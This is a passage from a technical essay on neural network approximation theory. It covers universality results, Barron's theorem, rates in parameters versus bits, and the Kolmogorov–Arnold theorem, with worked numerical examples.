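For x², the construction takes only two sigmoid units:

x² ≈ [σ(b + hx) + σ(b − hx) − 2σ(b)] / (h²σ″(b)).

With b = −1.317 and h = 0.34, the error stays below 0.01 on [0, 1], a tolerance for which the staircase with chosen breakpoints needed 49 units. However, both output weights are about 90, and the large terms almost cancel. Reducing the tolerance to 0.0001 requires no extra units, but the output weights rise to nearly 9,000.

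*A closer look at the approximation capabilities of neural networks* (Chong, 2020) shows that (d + k)!/(d! k!) units are enough to approximate any polynomial of degree k in d inputs, whatever the tolerance. For x², that is three units. The paper's bound for continuous functions in general, which relies on Jackson's theorem, gives 601 units for x² with a tolerance of 0.01.

The count holds for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. Chong states it for every continuous activation function that is not a polynomial, but ReLU is a counterexample. Three ReLU units make at most four straight pieces, and any such broken line differs from x² by at least 1/128 somewhere on [0, 1].

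The constants b inside the units matter too. Leshno and colleagues give the example of units sin(wx), which have no constants. These functions are all odd, meaning that changing the sign of x changes the sign of the output, so no sum of them can approximate cos x on [−1, 1]. The standard sigmoid has the same problem, because σ(t) − ½ is odd. Without the constants, any sigmoid network approximating x² has an error of at least ½ somewhere on [−1, 1]. Sutherland's formula for sigmoid networks omits these constants, and the argument works only if they are restored.

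### The same limits as polynomials

Park and Wojtowytsch prove an even closer connection with polynomials for activation functions given by a power series that converges for every input, such as eᵗ, sin t and the bell curve exp(−t²). If such a function is not a polynomial, the one-hidden-layer networks built from it have the same closure as the polynomials. The closure of a family is everything its members can approximate to within any tolerance.

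Networks can approximate polynomials through difference quotients, as above. Polynomials can also approximate networks, because cutting off each unit's power series after enough terms turns the whole network into a polynomial and hardly changes its values. Neither argument uses Weierstrass's theorem, so networks and polynomials would have the same limits even if polynomials were not universal.

This happens with complex numbers. The function 1/z is continuous on the ring between two circles around zero, but polynomials in z cannot approximate it arbitrarily closely there. The integral of 1/z once around the ring is 2πi, while the integral of every polynomial is zero, and two functions that are close everywhere on the ring have nearly equal integrals. Networks with these activation functions and complex weights therefore cannot approximate 1/z arbitrarily closely either.

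This result does not cover the standard sigmoid or ReLU, because the sigmoid's power series around zero converges only for |t| < π and ReLU has a corner. Leshno's theorem covers both for real inputs. Two families with the same closure can still need different numbers of parameters to reach the same accuracy, as the examples of x² and |x − ½| showed.

### One bend is enough

Modern networks contain parts that the classical theorem doesn't cover. Attention layers, which language models use to combine information from different words, apply a nonlinear function to many numbers at once. Kratsios (2020) observed in *The Universal Approximation Property* that researchers were still proving universality separately for each design. Kratsios characterised nearly all universal approximators, but in the language of dynamical systems, which makes the condition difficult to check for a given model.

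*Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues, June 2026) gives a much simpler criterion. For a broad class of network models of any depth, a model is universal exactly when it contains at least one nonlinearity that is not affine. An affine function is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant.

The criterion requires two assumptions. First, the model must be able to apply several nonlinearities side by side to separate inputs. Convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights across an image, restrict their weights too much for the theorem to apply without further assumptions. Second, the nonlinearities must be "definable", a condition from mathematical logic that excludes endless oscillation. The sine function on the whole real line fails this condition because it has infinitely many isolated zeros, although networks of sines are universal by Leshno's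 theorem. A companion paper, *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure Has Finite Sample Complexity* (2026), shows that the condition holds for most components in use, including ReLU, the sigmoid and mixture-of-experts layers, which send each input to a few specialised parts of the network.

One half of the theorem follows directly from the fact that composing affine functions gives another affine function. A model built only from affine functions can therefore produce only straight lines and their higher-dimensional equivalents, so its maximum error in approximating x² is at least ⅛.

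The older results suggest why the other half is true. A function that is affine along every straight line is affine, so a nonlinearity that is not affine, however many inputs it has, must be non-affine along some line. Restricted to that line, it is an ordinary activation function of one variable. If this function is not a polynomial, Leshno's theorem applies. If it is a polynomial, its degree is at least two, and extra layers supply the higher degrees. This argument doesn't use definability, which seems to matter more for the paper's other results, on how network size depends on the computation to be imitated.

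The bend in the activation function can be tiny. Let σ(t) = t for negative t and 1.001t for positive t, so the slope changes by only 0.1% at zero. Then σ(t) + σ(−t) = 0.001|t|, and two units with output weights of 1,000 reproduce |x − ½| exactly. Few people would choose to train networks with this activation function, but they are as universal as any others.

Kratsios and colleagues tell users that approximation power is "a baseline rather than a differentiator". They recommend comparing designs by other properties, such as built-in symmetries, stability, scalability and ease of training.

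## How many parameters are needed when there are many inputs

The counts so far have mostly been for single targets with one input, and the best method depended on the target. To compare methods without relying on one example, approximation theorists choose a class of targets and ask how large the error can be on the worst one. The answer depends heavily on the class and on the number of inputs, d.

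### Smooth functions

The standard class consists of the functions on the cube [0, 1]ᵈ whose values and partial derivatives up to order s all lie between −1 and 1. A larger s requires smoother functions. With s = 1, the derivative bounds limit only how steep the function is in each input, so the class includes functions with creases.

Pieces on a grid give a simple upper bound on the error. Cut the cube into kᵈ cells of side 1/k, and on each cell use the Taylor polynomial of degree s − 1, which matches the target and its first s − 1 derivatives at the centre. The error is of order k⁻ˢ. The number of parameters n is proportional to kᵈ, so the approximation rate is n^(−s/d), and a tolerance of ε takes about ε^(−d/s) parameters. If we ignore constant factors, a tolerance of 0.1 takes:

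| Inputs | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 3 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 100,000 | 100 |
| 784 | 10⁷⁸⁴ | 10³⁹² | 10¹⁵⁷ |

This is the curse of dimensionality again, but smoothness counteracts it, because only the ratio of s to d matters. With ten inputs, halving the error takes 1,024 times as many parameters if s = 1, but only twice as many if s = 10.

### A limit for every continuous method

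In 1989 Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli proved that no method can do better than a grid if its parameters depend continuously on the target, even if the approximation depends on the parameters in an arbitrary way. Yarotsky (2017), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, applies this result to networks. If the weights change continuously with the target, a network needs at least a constant times ε^(−d/s) weights to approximate every function in the class to within ε.

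The proof uses a target function made of many small bumps. For a method with n parameters, it divides the cube into at least n + 1 equal cells and places a bump in each of n + 1 cells, with each bump zero outside its own cell. Squeezing a bump to width 1/k multiplies its derivatives of order s by kˢ, so its height can be at most of order k⁻ˢ if the target is to stay in the class. Since k is of order n^(1/d), this height is of order n^(−s/d).

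We multiply each bump by its own number between −1 and 1 and add the results. The bumps don't overlap, so the sum is still in the class. We consider only the sums in which at least one multiplier is 1 or −1. The lists of multipliers for these sums form the surface of a cube in n + 1 dimensions, which we can deform into a sphere.

The method assigns n numbers to every point of this sphere, and these numbers vary continuously across it. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, some pair of opposite points must receive the same n numbers. (For n = 2, this means that at any moment two opposite points on the Earth have the same temperature and air pressure.) Here, the pair is a target f and its negative −f. Because they share the same parameters, the method produces the same approximation for both. At the top of a full-sized bump, f and −f differ by twice the bump's height, so the error for at least one of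 them is no smaller than that height.

For s = 1, the constants are easy to work out. A bump in a cell of side 1/k can be 1/(2k) high. With ten inputs and k = 5, the bumps are 0.1 high and there are 5¹⁰ cells, so an error below 0.1 requires at least 9.8 million parameters. A step function with cells of side 0.02 achieves an error of 0.1 with 50¹⁰ heights, which gives an upper bound of about 10¹⁷ parameters. The table's figure of 10¹⁰ lies between these bounds, but the constants could change it by several orders of magnitude.

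Continuity is reasonable to require, since measurements of a target are always slightly off and small changes in them shouldn't upset the whole fit. But it is restrictive. Yarotsky notes that a network's best weights generally do not depend continuously on the target, and without the requirement some deep networks have errors below the bound. Dropping it makes almost no difference for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks. DeVore and colleagues prove a lower bound of order (n log n)^(−s/d) on the uniform error of these networks without assuming continuity. They give each bump a plus or minus sign. If the error were smaller than the height of the bumps, the output would have the right sign at every peak. But such a network with n parameters can match every pattern of signs at no more than about n log n points, so with more bumps than that, the error for some pattern must be at least the height of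 the bumps.

### Polynomials, splines and networks

The older methods all reach the rate n^(−s/d). For example, a polynomial with degree below m in each input has mᵈ coefficients and an error of order m⁻ˢ. The same rate holds for the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared gap over the domain. *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (Mao and Xu, 2026) collects these results for polynomials, finite elements (polynomial pieces on a mesh) and kernels (weighted sums of copies of one bump, centred at different points). For pieces of a fixed degree, the rate stops improving once the target is smooth enough. Flat pieces, for instance, never do better than n^(−2/d).

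Hrushikesh Mhaskar showed in 1996 that a network with one hidden layer of smooth units also achieves a tolerance of ε with about ε^(−d/s) units. The construction of powers from sigmoids makes this plausible, because it needs only as many units as a polynomial of the same degree has coefficients, so the network has the same rate as the polynomial.

Yarotsky proves the corresponding result for deep ReLU networks, with ε^(−d/s) ln(1/ε) weights. The network joins Taylor polynomials on a grid by multiplying each one by a function that is 1 near its own grid point and slopes down to 0 further away. The logarithm appears because a ReLU network can only approximate multiplication. Only the weights that combine the products depend on the target function. The rest of the network is a fixed basis for the whole class, like a list of polynomials.

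DeVore and colleagues report that networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units achieve the rate n^(−s/d) for root-mean-square error when s is at most (d + 3)/2. The construction spreads the units' directions evenly and spaces the breakpoints equally, so again nothing inside the units depends on the target. With ten inputs, its rate improves with smoothness up to s = 6.5, whereas the rate for flat pieces on a mesh stops improving at s = 2. Polynomials share this advantage over flat pieces, so for this class as a whole the number of parameters gives no reason to prefer a network.

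### Barron's theorem

In 1993 the statistician Andrew Barron obtained a much better result for networks with one hidden layer by considering a different class of target functions. For this class, the root-mean-square error falls as n^(−1/2), where n is the number of hidden units, regardless of the number of inputs.

We pick the units at random. Suppose the target is the average of the squares of d inputs, A(x) = (x₁² + … + x_d²)/d. As shown in the section on step functions, x² is a sum of infinitely many steps, in which the step at b has weight 2b. These weights add up to 1, so we can treat them as probabilities. We choose one of the d inputs at random, choose a threshold b with probability proportional to b, and use the step that switches on when that input passes b. At any point x, this step is on with probability A(x).

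The average of n such steps therefore has expected value A(x) and variance A(x)(1 − A(x))/n. Averaged over the cube, the variance is 0.133/n for one input and 0.213/n for ten, and it stays below 0.223/n however many inputs there are. About 2,200 random steps therefore give an expected squared error of at most 0.0001, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 0.01. Some draw must be at least as good as the average draw, so some network of this size achieves that accuracy. The number of inputs drops out of the bound for the same reason that the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on how many people we ask and hardly at all on the size of the population.

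To cover other targets, Barron starts from waves. Suppose that on the domain f is a sum, or an integral, of waves, and let f̂(ω) be the height of the wave with frequency ω. The frequency is a list of d numbers, and |ω| is its length. Barron's condition is

∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω ≤ C.

A wave's height times its frequency is its steepest slope, so C limits the total steepness of all the waves.

On a ball of radius 1, a wave varies in only one direction, over a length of at most 2, so its rises and falls add up to at most twice its steepest slope. We can write it as a constant plus steps whose weights have that total size. Adding up all the waves gives f as a constant plus steps of total weight V, where V is at most 2C. We then draw n steps independently, with probabilities proportional to the sizes of their weights, and give each a coefficient of V/n or −V/n to match the sign of its weight. This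 averages n draws that are each at most V in size, so the mean squared error is at most V²/n, and the root-mean-square error is at most 2C/√n.

For C = 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, 400 units are enough. With ten inputs, the network has 4,801 parameters, compared with the 10¹⁰ in the table above. Berzal describes the result as "breaking the curse of dimensionality".

With one input, approximating x² with a root-mean-square error of 0.01 takes about 1,300 randomly sampled steps, whereas 49 well-placed steps keep the error within 0.01 everywhere. The bound also covers only the average error, so the error at particular points may be much larger.

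### Fixed bases fall behind

Barron also proved that no fixed basis can match this rate when there are many inputs. For any n functions chosen in advance, some target in the class has an error of order at least n^(−1/d). With ten inputs, halving that error takes 1,024 times as many functions, whereas the sampling bound requires only four times as many units.

The reason is that the class contains a huge number of mutually orthogonal waves. On the cube with 100 inputs, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ waves cos(2πk·x) in which every entry of k is 0 or 1 and at least one is 1. Each satisfies Barron's condition with C = 63, and the product of any two different ones averages to zero over the cube.

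Suppose we fix a basis of 6 × 10²⁹ functions, half as many as there are waves. Because the waves are orthogonal in this sense, each basis function can account for at most one wave's worth of squared size, summed over all the waves. The whole basis therefore accounts for at most half of a wave's squared size on average, so it misses at least half for some wave. The root-mean-square error for that wave is at least 0.5, not much better than the 0.71 from approximating it by zero.

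For every target with C = 63, V is at most 630, because the cube is 10 units across at its widest. If we can choose the steps after seeing the target, the sampling bound then guarantees an error of at most 0.5 with about 1.6 million steps. The same argument with higher frequencies gives the general lower bound, because the number of waves up to frequency m grows as mᵈ, while Barron's condition still allows each wave a height of order 1/m.

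This result favours networks and, unlike universality, distinguishes them from polynomials, equal steps and truncated Fourier series. On Barron's class, an adaptive basis outperforms every fixed one by a margin that grows with the number of inputs.

### Choosing waves instead of neurons

A Fourier series can also adapt to the target if we keep its n largest coefficients, whatever their frequencies. Suppose the absolute values of all the coefficients add up to S. The n-th largest is then at most S/n in size, since otherwise the first n would add up to more than S. Every omitted coefficient is no larger than that, so the squares of the omitted ones add up to at most (S/n) × S. The root-mean-square error is therefore at most S/√n, the same rate as for the network.

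For a periodic target that meets Barron's condition, waves give an even smaller error. We keep the waves with the n lowest frequencies and, from the rest, the n with the largest coefficients. The coefficients outside the low frequencies have a total size of order C/n^(1/d), so the error is of order n^(−1/2 − 1/d). To record a chosen wave, we need its d whole-number frequencies and its coefficients, about as many numbers as the d + 2 parameters of a sigmoid unit. In the example with 100 inputs, one wave reproduces the target exactly.

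Almost any collection of functions could replace the steps. Siegel and Xu (2021), in *Sharp Lower Bounds on the Approximation Rate of Shallow Neural Networks*, state a classical result by Bernard Maurey for an arbitrary "dictionary", a set of functions whose sizes stay below a fixed limit. If the target is a weighted sum of dictionary members, or a limit of such sums, and the weights have a total size of V, then some weighted sum of n members approximates it with an error of order V/√n. The sampling argument also proves this, because it doesn't depend on the shape of a step. The dictionary could consist of waves, or of the boxes that decision trees use.

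Neither sampling nor Maurey's theorem gives a practical method, because both start from a complete decomposition of the target. DeVore and colleagues point to greedy algorithms, which build the approximation one member at a time, each chosen to fit the remaining error, and reach the same rate. But every step requires a search through the whole dictionary, and Siegel and Xu note that for shallow networks this search is often NP-hard. Picking the largest Fourier coefficients from an enormous list of waves isn't easy either.

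### How much the condition demands

The exponent in Barron's theorem doesn't depend on d, but the constant C can. For the bell curve exp(−|x|²/2), C is at most √d, which is only 10 for 100 inputs. For other targets it grows exponentially. Take

f(x) = cos(sin x₁ + sin x₂ + … + sin x_d).

This function stays between −1 and 1, but the heights of the waves in its Fourier series add up to about ½ × 1.92ᵈ. That is 340 for ten inputs and about 10²⁸ for 100. Barron's constant for the series is even larger, because it multiplies each height by the frequency. With 100 inputs, the theorem would promise an improvement on the constant zero only for networks of more than 10⁵⁶ units. That doesn't prove that shallow networks need so many, only that the theorem is no help here. (A second hidden layer makes this target easy, because the network can add up the sines first and then apply a single cosine.)

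DeVore and colleagues make the related point that the condition for membership gets much stronger as d grows. The classical rate, n^(−s/d), shows how much smoothness a dimension-free exponent usually requires. Polynomials achieve n^(−1/2) if s = d/2. The target then has five bounded derivatives if there are ten inputs, and 392 if the input is a small photograph with 784 pixel values.

Mao and Xu develop this into a general objection. They measure the size of a class of functions by how many bits it takes to describe any member to a given accuracy. By this measure, a class of the Barron type is about as small as a class of functions with slightly more than d/2 derivatives. They conclude that dimension-independent rates come from the small complexity of the target class rather than from "an intrinsic advantage of the network architecture".

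The small size of the two classes seems to explain why a good exponent is possible, but it doesn't remove the difference between fixed and adaptive bases. The classes are about equally large, yet polynomials reach the rate on one of them, while no fixed basis reaches it on Barron's class. To reach it there, we have to choose the basis functions to suit the target.

Fixed bases can also avoid the curse of dimensionality on other restricted classes of functions. Mao and Xu give the example of sparse grids, which combine tent functions of many widths but leave out most of the combinations that are narrow in several inputs at once. If the target has bounded mixed derivatives, up to second order in every input simultaneously, the error is at most of order n⁻²(log n)^(3(d−1)). The exponent of n again doesn't depend on d, but with ten inputs the logarithm is raised to the power 27. If we ignore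 constants and use natural logarithms, the bound then falls below 1 only when n exceeds about 10²³, so the good exponent may be of little use at any size we could build.

### Sharper rates

Later work improved on n^(−1/2). The natural setting is the class of all functions that are limits of weighted sums of units, with weights of total size at most 1. For steps, Yuly Makovoz improved the rate to n^(−1/2 − 1/(2d)) in 1996. The corresponding rate for ReLU units is n^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)). Siegel and Xu prove that neither exponent can be improved, even under a weaker limit on the output weights. For fixed bases, they show that the error on the same classes falls no faster than n^(−1/(2d)) for steps and n^(−3/(2d)) for ReLU. With ten inputs, halving the error multiplies the number of functions by these factors:

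| Class built from | Fixed basis | Units chosen for the target |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | about 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| ReLU units | about 100 | 2.9 |

The gap is enormous, but these classes are built from the same units that approximate them so well. A class built from waves or boxes would give those units the same advantage. Barron's own condition is fairer because it isn't defined in terms of neurons, but it is also narrower. Siegel and Xu show that it excludes a significant part of the class built from steps. For Barron classes that weight high frequencies more heavily, *Nonlocal techniques for the analysis of deep ReLU neural network approximations* (2025) discusses an improvement in the exponent from ½ to ½ + s/d, where s is the order of the class.

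The result of a recent comparison also depends on which methods the networks are compared with. Wang (2026), in *Sharp approximation rates for shallow ReLU neural networks on critical Besov classes*, studies very smooth functions whose detail may be concentrated in a few places. In one case with three inputs, the error of the best ReLU network falls as n^(−1.25), while flat finite elements on a mesh of well-proportioned cells manage at most n^(−0.67). Wang limits the claim to the best possible approximation, leaving out training and computing costs, and to finite elements of fixed degree. The functions in this case have seven derivatives in a suitable averaged sense, and flat pieces can't make use of that smoothness. For wavelets that are smooth enough and chosen to suit the target, DeVore and colleagues give a general rate of n^(−s/d). Here s = 7 and d = 3, so the error falls as n^(−2.33),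 considerably faster than the network's.

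## Why a bare count of parameters can mislead

Each parameter counts as one in the previous section's rates, whether its value is 2 or a number with a thousand digits. Since a real number can have any number of digits, a formula with few parameters can store a lot of information in each of them. In extreme cases a single parameter is enough to fit anything, so the count does not measure how hard the target was to approximate.

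### One frequency, any labels

Suppose we want sin(ωx) to be positive at 0.1, negative at 0.01 and 0.001, and positive at 0.0001. The frequency ω = 1101π works. At the four points, ωx is 110.1π, 11.01π, 1.101π and 0.1101π, and the sine is positive just above an even multiple of π and negative just above an odd one. Each sign therefore depends on a different digit of 01101, and the final 1 keeps the values away from zero. For a thousand such points, the multiplier of π would need about a thousand digits, but ω would still be the only parameter.

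The VC dimension of a family of functions is the largest number of points on which it can produce every pattern of labels. The waves c·sin(ωx) have infinite VC dimension. In *Structure of universal formulas*, Yarotsky (2023) proves the stronger result that these waves can come arbitrarily close to any values, not just match any signs, on every finite set of rationally independent points. Points are rationally independent if integer multiples of them sum to zero only when every multiplier is zero. As ω grows, the positions of such points within the wave's cycle eventually come close to every possible combination.

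The points have to be suitable. For example, no wave of this kind has the signs +, +, +, −, + on five equally spaced points. If a wave has values g₁ to g₅ at these points and v is ω times the spacing, then g₁ + g₃ = 2cos(v)·g₂ and g₃ + g₅ = 2cos(v)·g₄. With these signs, cos(v) would have to be positive in the first equation and negative in the second. So the UCSD post's claim that such waves can label any data set is too strong. Yarotsky shows that adding more waves doesn't remove the problem as long as their number is fixed.

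### A table in the digits of one number

A more direct trick is to write a whole table into one number. Ten equal steps for x² have the midpoint heights 0.0025, 0.0225 and so on up to 0.9025. If we keep two decimals of each and write them in a row, we get

w = 0.00 02 06 12 20 30 42 56 72 90.

To approximate x² at x = 0.37, which lies in the fourth piece, we multiply w by 100³, drop the whole-number part and read the first two digits after the decimal point. They give 0.12, while the true value is 0.1369. The single parameter w replaces ten, but it has as many digits as all ten combined. A hundred steps would take 200 digits, but a standard 64-bit floating-point number holds about 16.

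Mao and Xu give a formula with three parameters that can approximate any continuous function on [0, 1] to within any tolerance:

θ₁ cos(θ₂ cos⌊θ₃x⌋),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. It looks like a network of cosines, but it is a step function with equal pieces. The rounding gives the number k of the piece that contains x. The values cos k are rationally independent, so a suitable θ₂ brings cos(θ₂ cos k) close to any desired height between −1 and 1 on all the pieces at once, and θ₁ sets the scale. For x² and a tolerance of 0.01, we can take θ₁ = 1 and θ₃ just under 100. By a rough probability estimate, the smallest suitable θ₂ then has about 250 digits, two or three for each step.

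### Networks of fixed size

In 1999 Vitaly Maiorov and Allan Pinkus found an activation function with which 9d + 3 units in two hidden layers can approximate every continuous function of d inputs to within any tolerance. *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature* (Ismailov, 2024) describes a later construction with 3d + 2 units. One hidden layer of fixed size can be enough only if there is one input, in which case one unit is enough.

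The proof for one input is short. The polynomials with rational coefficients can be listed as p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. We build an activation function σ that copies p₁ on one interval of length 1, p₂ on another further along, and so on, with smooth joins in between. By Weierstrass's theorem, some polynomial on the list is within the tolerance of the target, and the unit σ(x − θ) reproduces it when θ shifts that polynomial's interval onto the input range. If the target is itself on the list, as x² is, the fit is exact.

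The shift θ has to identify the polynomial, though. If we allow degree 9 and coefficients between −10 and 10 with three decimals, there are about 10⁴³ polynomials, so most of their positions in the list have about 43 digits, as many as it takes to write out the ten coefficients. The activation function can look ordinary. Maiorov and Pinkus's is smooth and rises steadily like any sigmoid.

Yarotsky also discusses universal formulas without a specially built activation, including one by Michael Boshernitzan with four parameters and an integral, and a fixed-size network of sine and arcsine units. He gives a simple limit on what they can do on a real computer. With p parameters of B bits each, there are at most 2ᵖᴮ different outputs. To fit N independent values between −M and M to within ε, we therefore need

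N log₂(M/ε) ≤ pB.

Four parameters of 64 bits each can fit at most 38 values between −1 and 1 to within 0.01.

### Deep ReLU networks and weights that jump

Ordinary ReLU networks allow a milder version of the trick. A target has Hölder exponent r, where r is at most 1, if |f(x) − f(y)| is at most a constant times |x − y|ʳ. An exponent of 1 limits the slope, and √x has exponent ½. If the parameters depend continuously on the target, the error for this class cannot fall faster than n^(−r/d). Yarotsky proved in 2018 that deep ReLU networks can reach rates up to n^(−2r/d) if the weights may jump as the target changes. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk extend this to smoother targets in *The phase diagram of approximation rates for deep neural networks*.

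For a target with one input and a slope of at most 1, the construction works roughly as follows. We cut [0, 1] into 10,000 pieces and round the target down to a multiple of 0.0001 at the start of each. From one piece to the next, the rounded value rises or falls by 0.0001 or stays the same, so one of three symbols records the change. We then group the pieces into 100 blocks and store the 100 symbols of each block in the digits of a single weight.

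For a given x, the network selects the weight for the right block and decodes its symbols in order until it reaches the piece containing x. To extract a digit, it multiplies the weight and subtracts the whole part. ReLU units can approximate the jumps in the whole part with steep ramps. Each digit requires more layers, but all the blocks share one decoder. The network therefore needs about 100 stored weights and a chain of 100 decoding steps, instead of 10,000 stored heights. In general, M pieces take about 2√M parameters, up to a constant factor. The error is still of order 1/M, so with n parameters it falls as 1/n² instead of 1/n.

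No arrangement can improve the exponent further, because the VC dimension of a ReLU network with n weights is at most of order n², and a faster rate would mean the network could match every pattern of signs on more points than that. The doubled exponent also does not remove the curse of dimensionality. With ten inputs and r = 1, halving the error still takes 32 times as many weights, instead of 1,024 times.

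### What space-filling costs

DeVore and colleagues explain these fast rates geometrically. As we vary the n parameters of a network, the functions it computes trace out a surface with at most n dimensions in the space of all functions. A surface that folds back and forth enough can pass close to every function in a large class. Even a curve can do this. If we choose finitely many functions such that every target is within ε of one of them, and draw a curve through them all, then a single parameter, the position along the curve, is enough to approximate any target to within ε.

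They call such curves "useless in numerical analysis" because a small change in the parameter generally changes the output a great deal. For example, lowering the number w above by 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ reduces the last height from 0.90 to 0.40. In the deep ReLU construction, each decoding step at least doubles any error in the weight, so 100 steps multiply it by at least 10³⁰.

Two nearly identical targets may also have parameters that are far apart. Hutter points out that gradient descent may then have to travel a long way through parameter space, passing through bad approximations, to improve the approximation slightly. DeVore and colleagues therefore ask for stability, meaning that a small change in either the target or the parameters should change the approximation only slightly. Continuity alone does not guarantee this, since a continuous dependence can still be extremely steep.

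A shallow network can also have a mild form of this problem. The earlier approximation of x² uses two sigmoid units whose large terms nearly cancel. Tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds no parameters, but each output weight has to be correct to about four more digits.

### Counting bits

We can avoid these difficulties by counting the bits needed to write the parameters down. The metric entropy of a class of targets at tolerance ε is the number of bits needed to specify, for any target in the class, a function within ε of it. This is the base-2 logarithm of the size of the smallest set of functions that includes at least one within ε of each target.

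A simple example is the class of functions on [0, 1] that start at 0 and have a slope between −1 and 1 everywhere. We cut the interval into 100 equal pieces and consider the zigzags that start at 0 and have slope 1 or −1 on each piece. Every function in the class stays within 0.01 of one of these zigzags, which we build from left to right by choosing, on each piece, the direction that ends closer to the function. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such zigzags, so 100 bits are enough to specify any function in the class to within 0.01.

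Almost as many bits are necessary. Any two different zigzags with 99 pieces are 2/99 apart by the end of the first piece on which they differ. That is more than 0.02, so no single function can be within 0.01 of both. All 2⁹⁹ zigzags therefore need different approximations, and 98 bits can distinguish only 2⁹⁸.

The argument holds however the bits produce the approximation, whether they encode the coefficients of a polynomial, the weights of a network or the digits of one enormous frequency. With m bits there are at most 2ᵐ outputs, so if covering the class to a given accuracy takes more than that, some target is not approximated that accurately. Mao and Xu state that the smallest worst-case error achievable with m bits exactly equals the one given by the metric entropy.

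For functions of d inputs with s bounded derivatives, Andrey Kolmogorov showed that the entropy grows as ε^(−d/s), which is the same exponent as in the classical count of parameters. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk work out how different networks divide this information among their weights. For one input, a slope of at most 1 and a tolerance of 0.0001, their formulas give the following, if we ignore constant factors:

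| Network | Weights that store the target | Bits in each | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, weights vary continuously | 10,000 | 13 | 130,000 |
| Deep ReLU, fastest rate | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| ReLU and sine units together | 1 | 130,000 | 130,000 |

In the last row, the error falls almost exponentially as the network grows, even though only one weight depends on the target. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk don't think such a network could be built with practical technology. The total bits differ by only a logarithmic factor, while the number of weights varies by a factor of 10,000.

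For stable methods, counting parameters and counting bits give similar results. DeVore and colleagues report that if a method with n parameters is stable in both directions, its error can't fall at a faster power of n than the error achievable with n bits. Conversely, for root-mean-square error, some stable method with 26n parameters has at most three times the smallest error possible with n bits. The proof doesn't give a practical way to construct that method, and the best stable rates for ReLU networks are still unknown. So the number of parameters is a reasonable measure when each one needs only a modest number of digits.

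### Do networks escape the curse in bits?

Mao and Xu apply this to the claims that networks beat the curse of dimensionality. They round every parameter of a method to a fixed number of bits. To keep the method's accuracy, each parameter needs roughly log(MS/ε) bits, where M is the parameter's size, S is the output's sensitivity to it, and ε is the error.

For polynomials, finite elements, kernels and networks with one hidden layer, the sizes of the parameters and the output's sensitivity to them grow at most as a power of the number of parameters N. Each parameter then needs only about log N bits, so the approximation rate in bits matches the rate in parameters up to a logarithmic factor, including for the dimension-free rates on Barron-type classes. In bits, one-hidden-layer ReLU networks come close to the best possible rate on the class built from ReLU units, and polynomials come close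 to the same rate on functions with (d + 3)/2 derivatives, a class with the same entropy.

These are two different classes, though. On Barron's class, a fixed basis still needs an enormous number of functions when there are many inputs, and each function's coefficient takes at least one bit to store.

Deep ReLU networks differ because sensitivities multiply from layer to layer. Mao and Xu's bound requires about N² bits for each of the N weights, or N³ in total. For a function with ten inputs and five derivatives, halving the error takes four times as many polynomial coefficients but only twice as many network weights. The number of bits, however, still grows about fourfold for polynomials and eightfold for the network.

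The factor of eight is probably too high. Mao and Xu concede that a more refined construction might improve it, and their calculation gives every weight the same high precision. In Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk's construction, most of the weights belong to the decoder and are the same for every target. If we count only the weights that store the target, the factor is four again. Deep networks therefore seem to need about as many bits as polynomials on these classes, and the entropy bound rules out a better exponent for either.

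### The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem

People sometimes cite the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem as a guarantee that a small network can compute anything. According to the theorem, every continuous function on the cube [0, 1]ᵈ, with d at least 2, is exactly

f(x₁, …, x_d) = Σ Φ_q(φ_q,₁(x₁) + … + φ_q,_d(x_d)), with q = 1, …, 2d + 1,

where all the Φ and φ are continuous functions of one variable. The inner functions φ are the same for every target, but the outer functions Φ depend on f. With two inputs there are ten inner functions and five outer ones, and the formula looks like a small network with two hidden layers.

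In an ordinary network, however, we choose the activation function first and then fit numbers to the target. Here we have to fit whole functions. The formula has a fixed number of them, but no fixed number of parameters describes them. The inner functions are also awkward because, as Hutter notes, they are based on Cantor functions, which climb continuously from 0 to 1 but are flat almost everywhere.

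The theorem reduces the number of inputs, but metric entropy shows that the outer functions can't all be simple. In one version of the theorem, a single outer function g replaces all the Φ, so g contains everything that distinguishes one target from another. With two inputs, partial derivatives between −1 and 1, and a tolerance of 0.0001, we can put a bump slightly higher than 0.0001, pointing up or down, in each of 4,999² cells. Specifying a target therefore takes at least 24.99 million bits. The formula adds up five values of g, so we need g to within 0.00002. If g had a slope of at most 1, about 50,000 bits would be enough to specify it that precisely. So for some of these targets, g must have a slope of about 500 or more, and the required slope grows without limit as the tolerance shrinks.

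Ismailov also points out that many papers misapply the theorem to discontinuous functions or to domains without their edges, neither of which the original covers. The paper that introduced Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, a design inspired by the theorem, describes addition as the only true function of several variables. Ismailov agrees, but notes that this follows from a later extension of the theorem to discontinuous functions.

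Combining the theorem with a special activation function gives a fixed-size guarantee. Maiti, Michelle and Yang (2024), in *Optimal Neural Network Approximation for High-Dimensional Continuous Functions*, use one that is a triangular wave to the right of zero and a flattening curve to the left. They prove that 10,889d + 10,887 nonzero parameters are enough to approximate any continuous function of d variables to any tolerance. They call this number optimal in the sense that it grows only linearly with d, and contrast it with methods that need exponentially many parameters.

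For ten inputs, the formula allows 119,777 parameters. With partial derivatives between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, a target can have 49¹⁰ bumps whose signs the approximation has to get right. Specifying those signs takes about 8 × 10¹⁶ bits, so to approximate every target in the class, the parameters would need an average of more than 600 billion bits each.

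## What depth adds, and for which functions

For the worst targets in a large class, extra layers can't reduce the number of bits a network has to store. But many targets are far easier than the worst one, and for some of them, the simplest being x², a deep network can be much smaller than a shallow one.

### Folding the interval

Yarotsky approximates x² with the tent function

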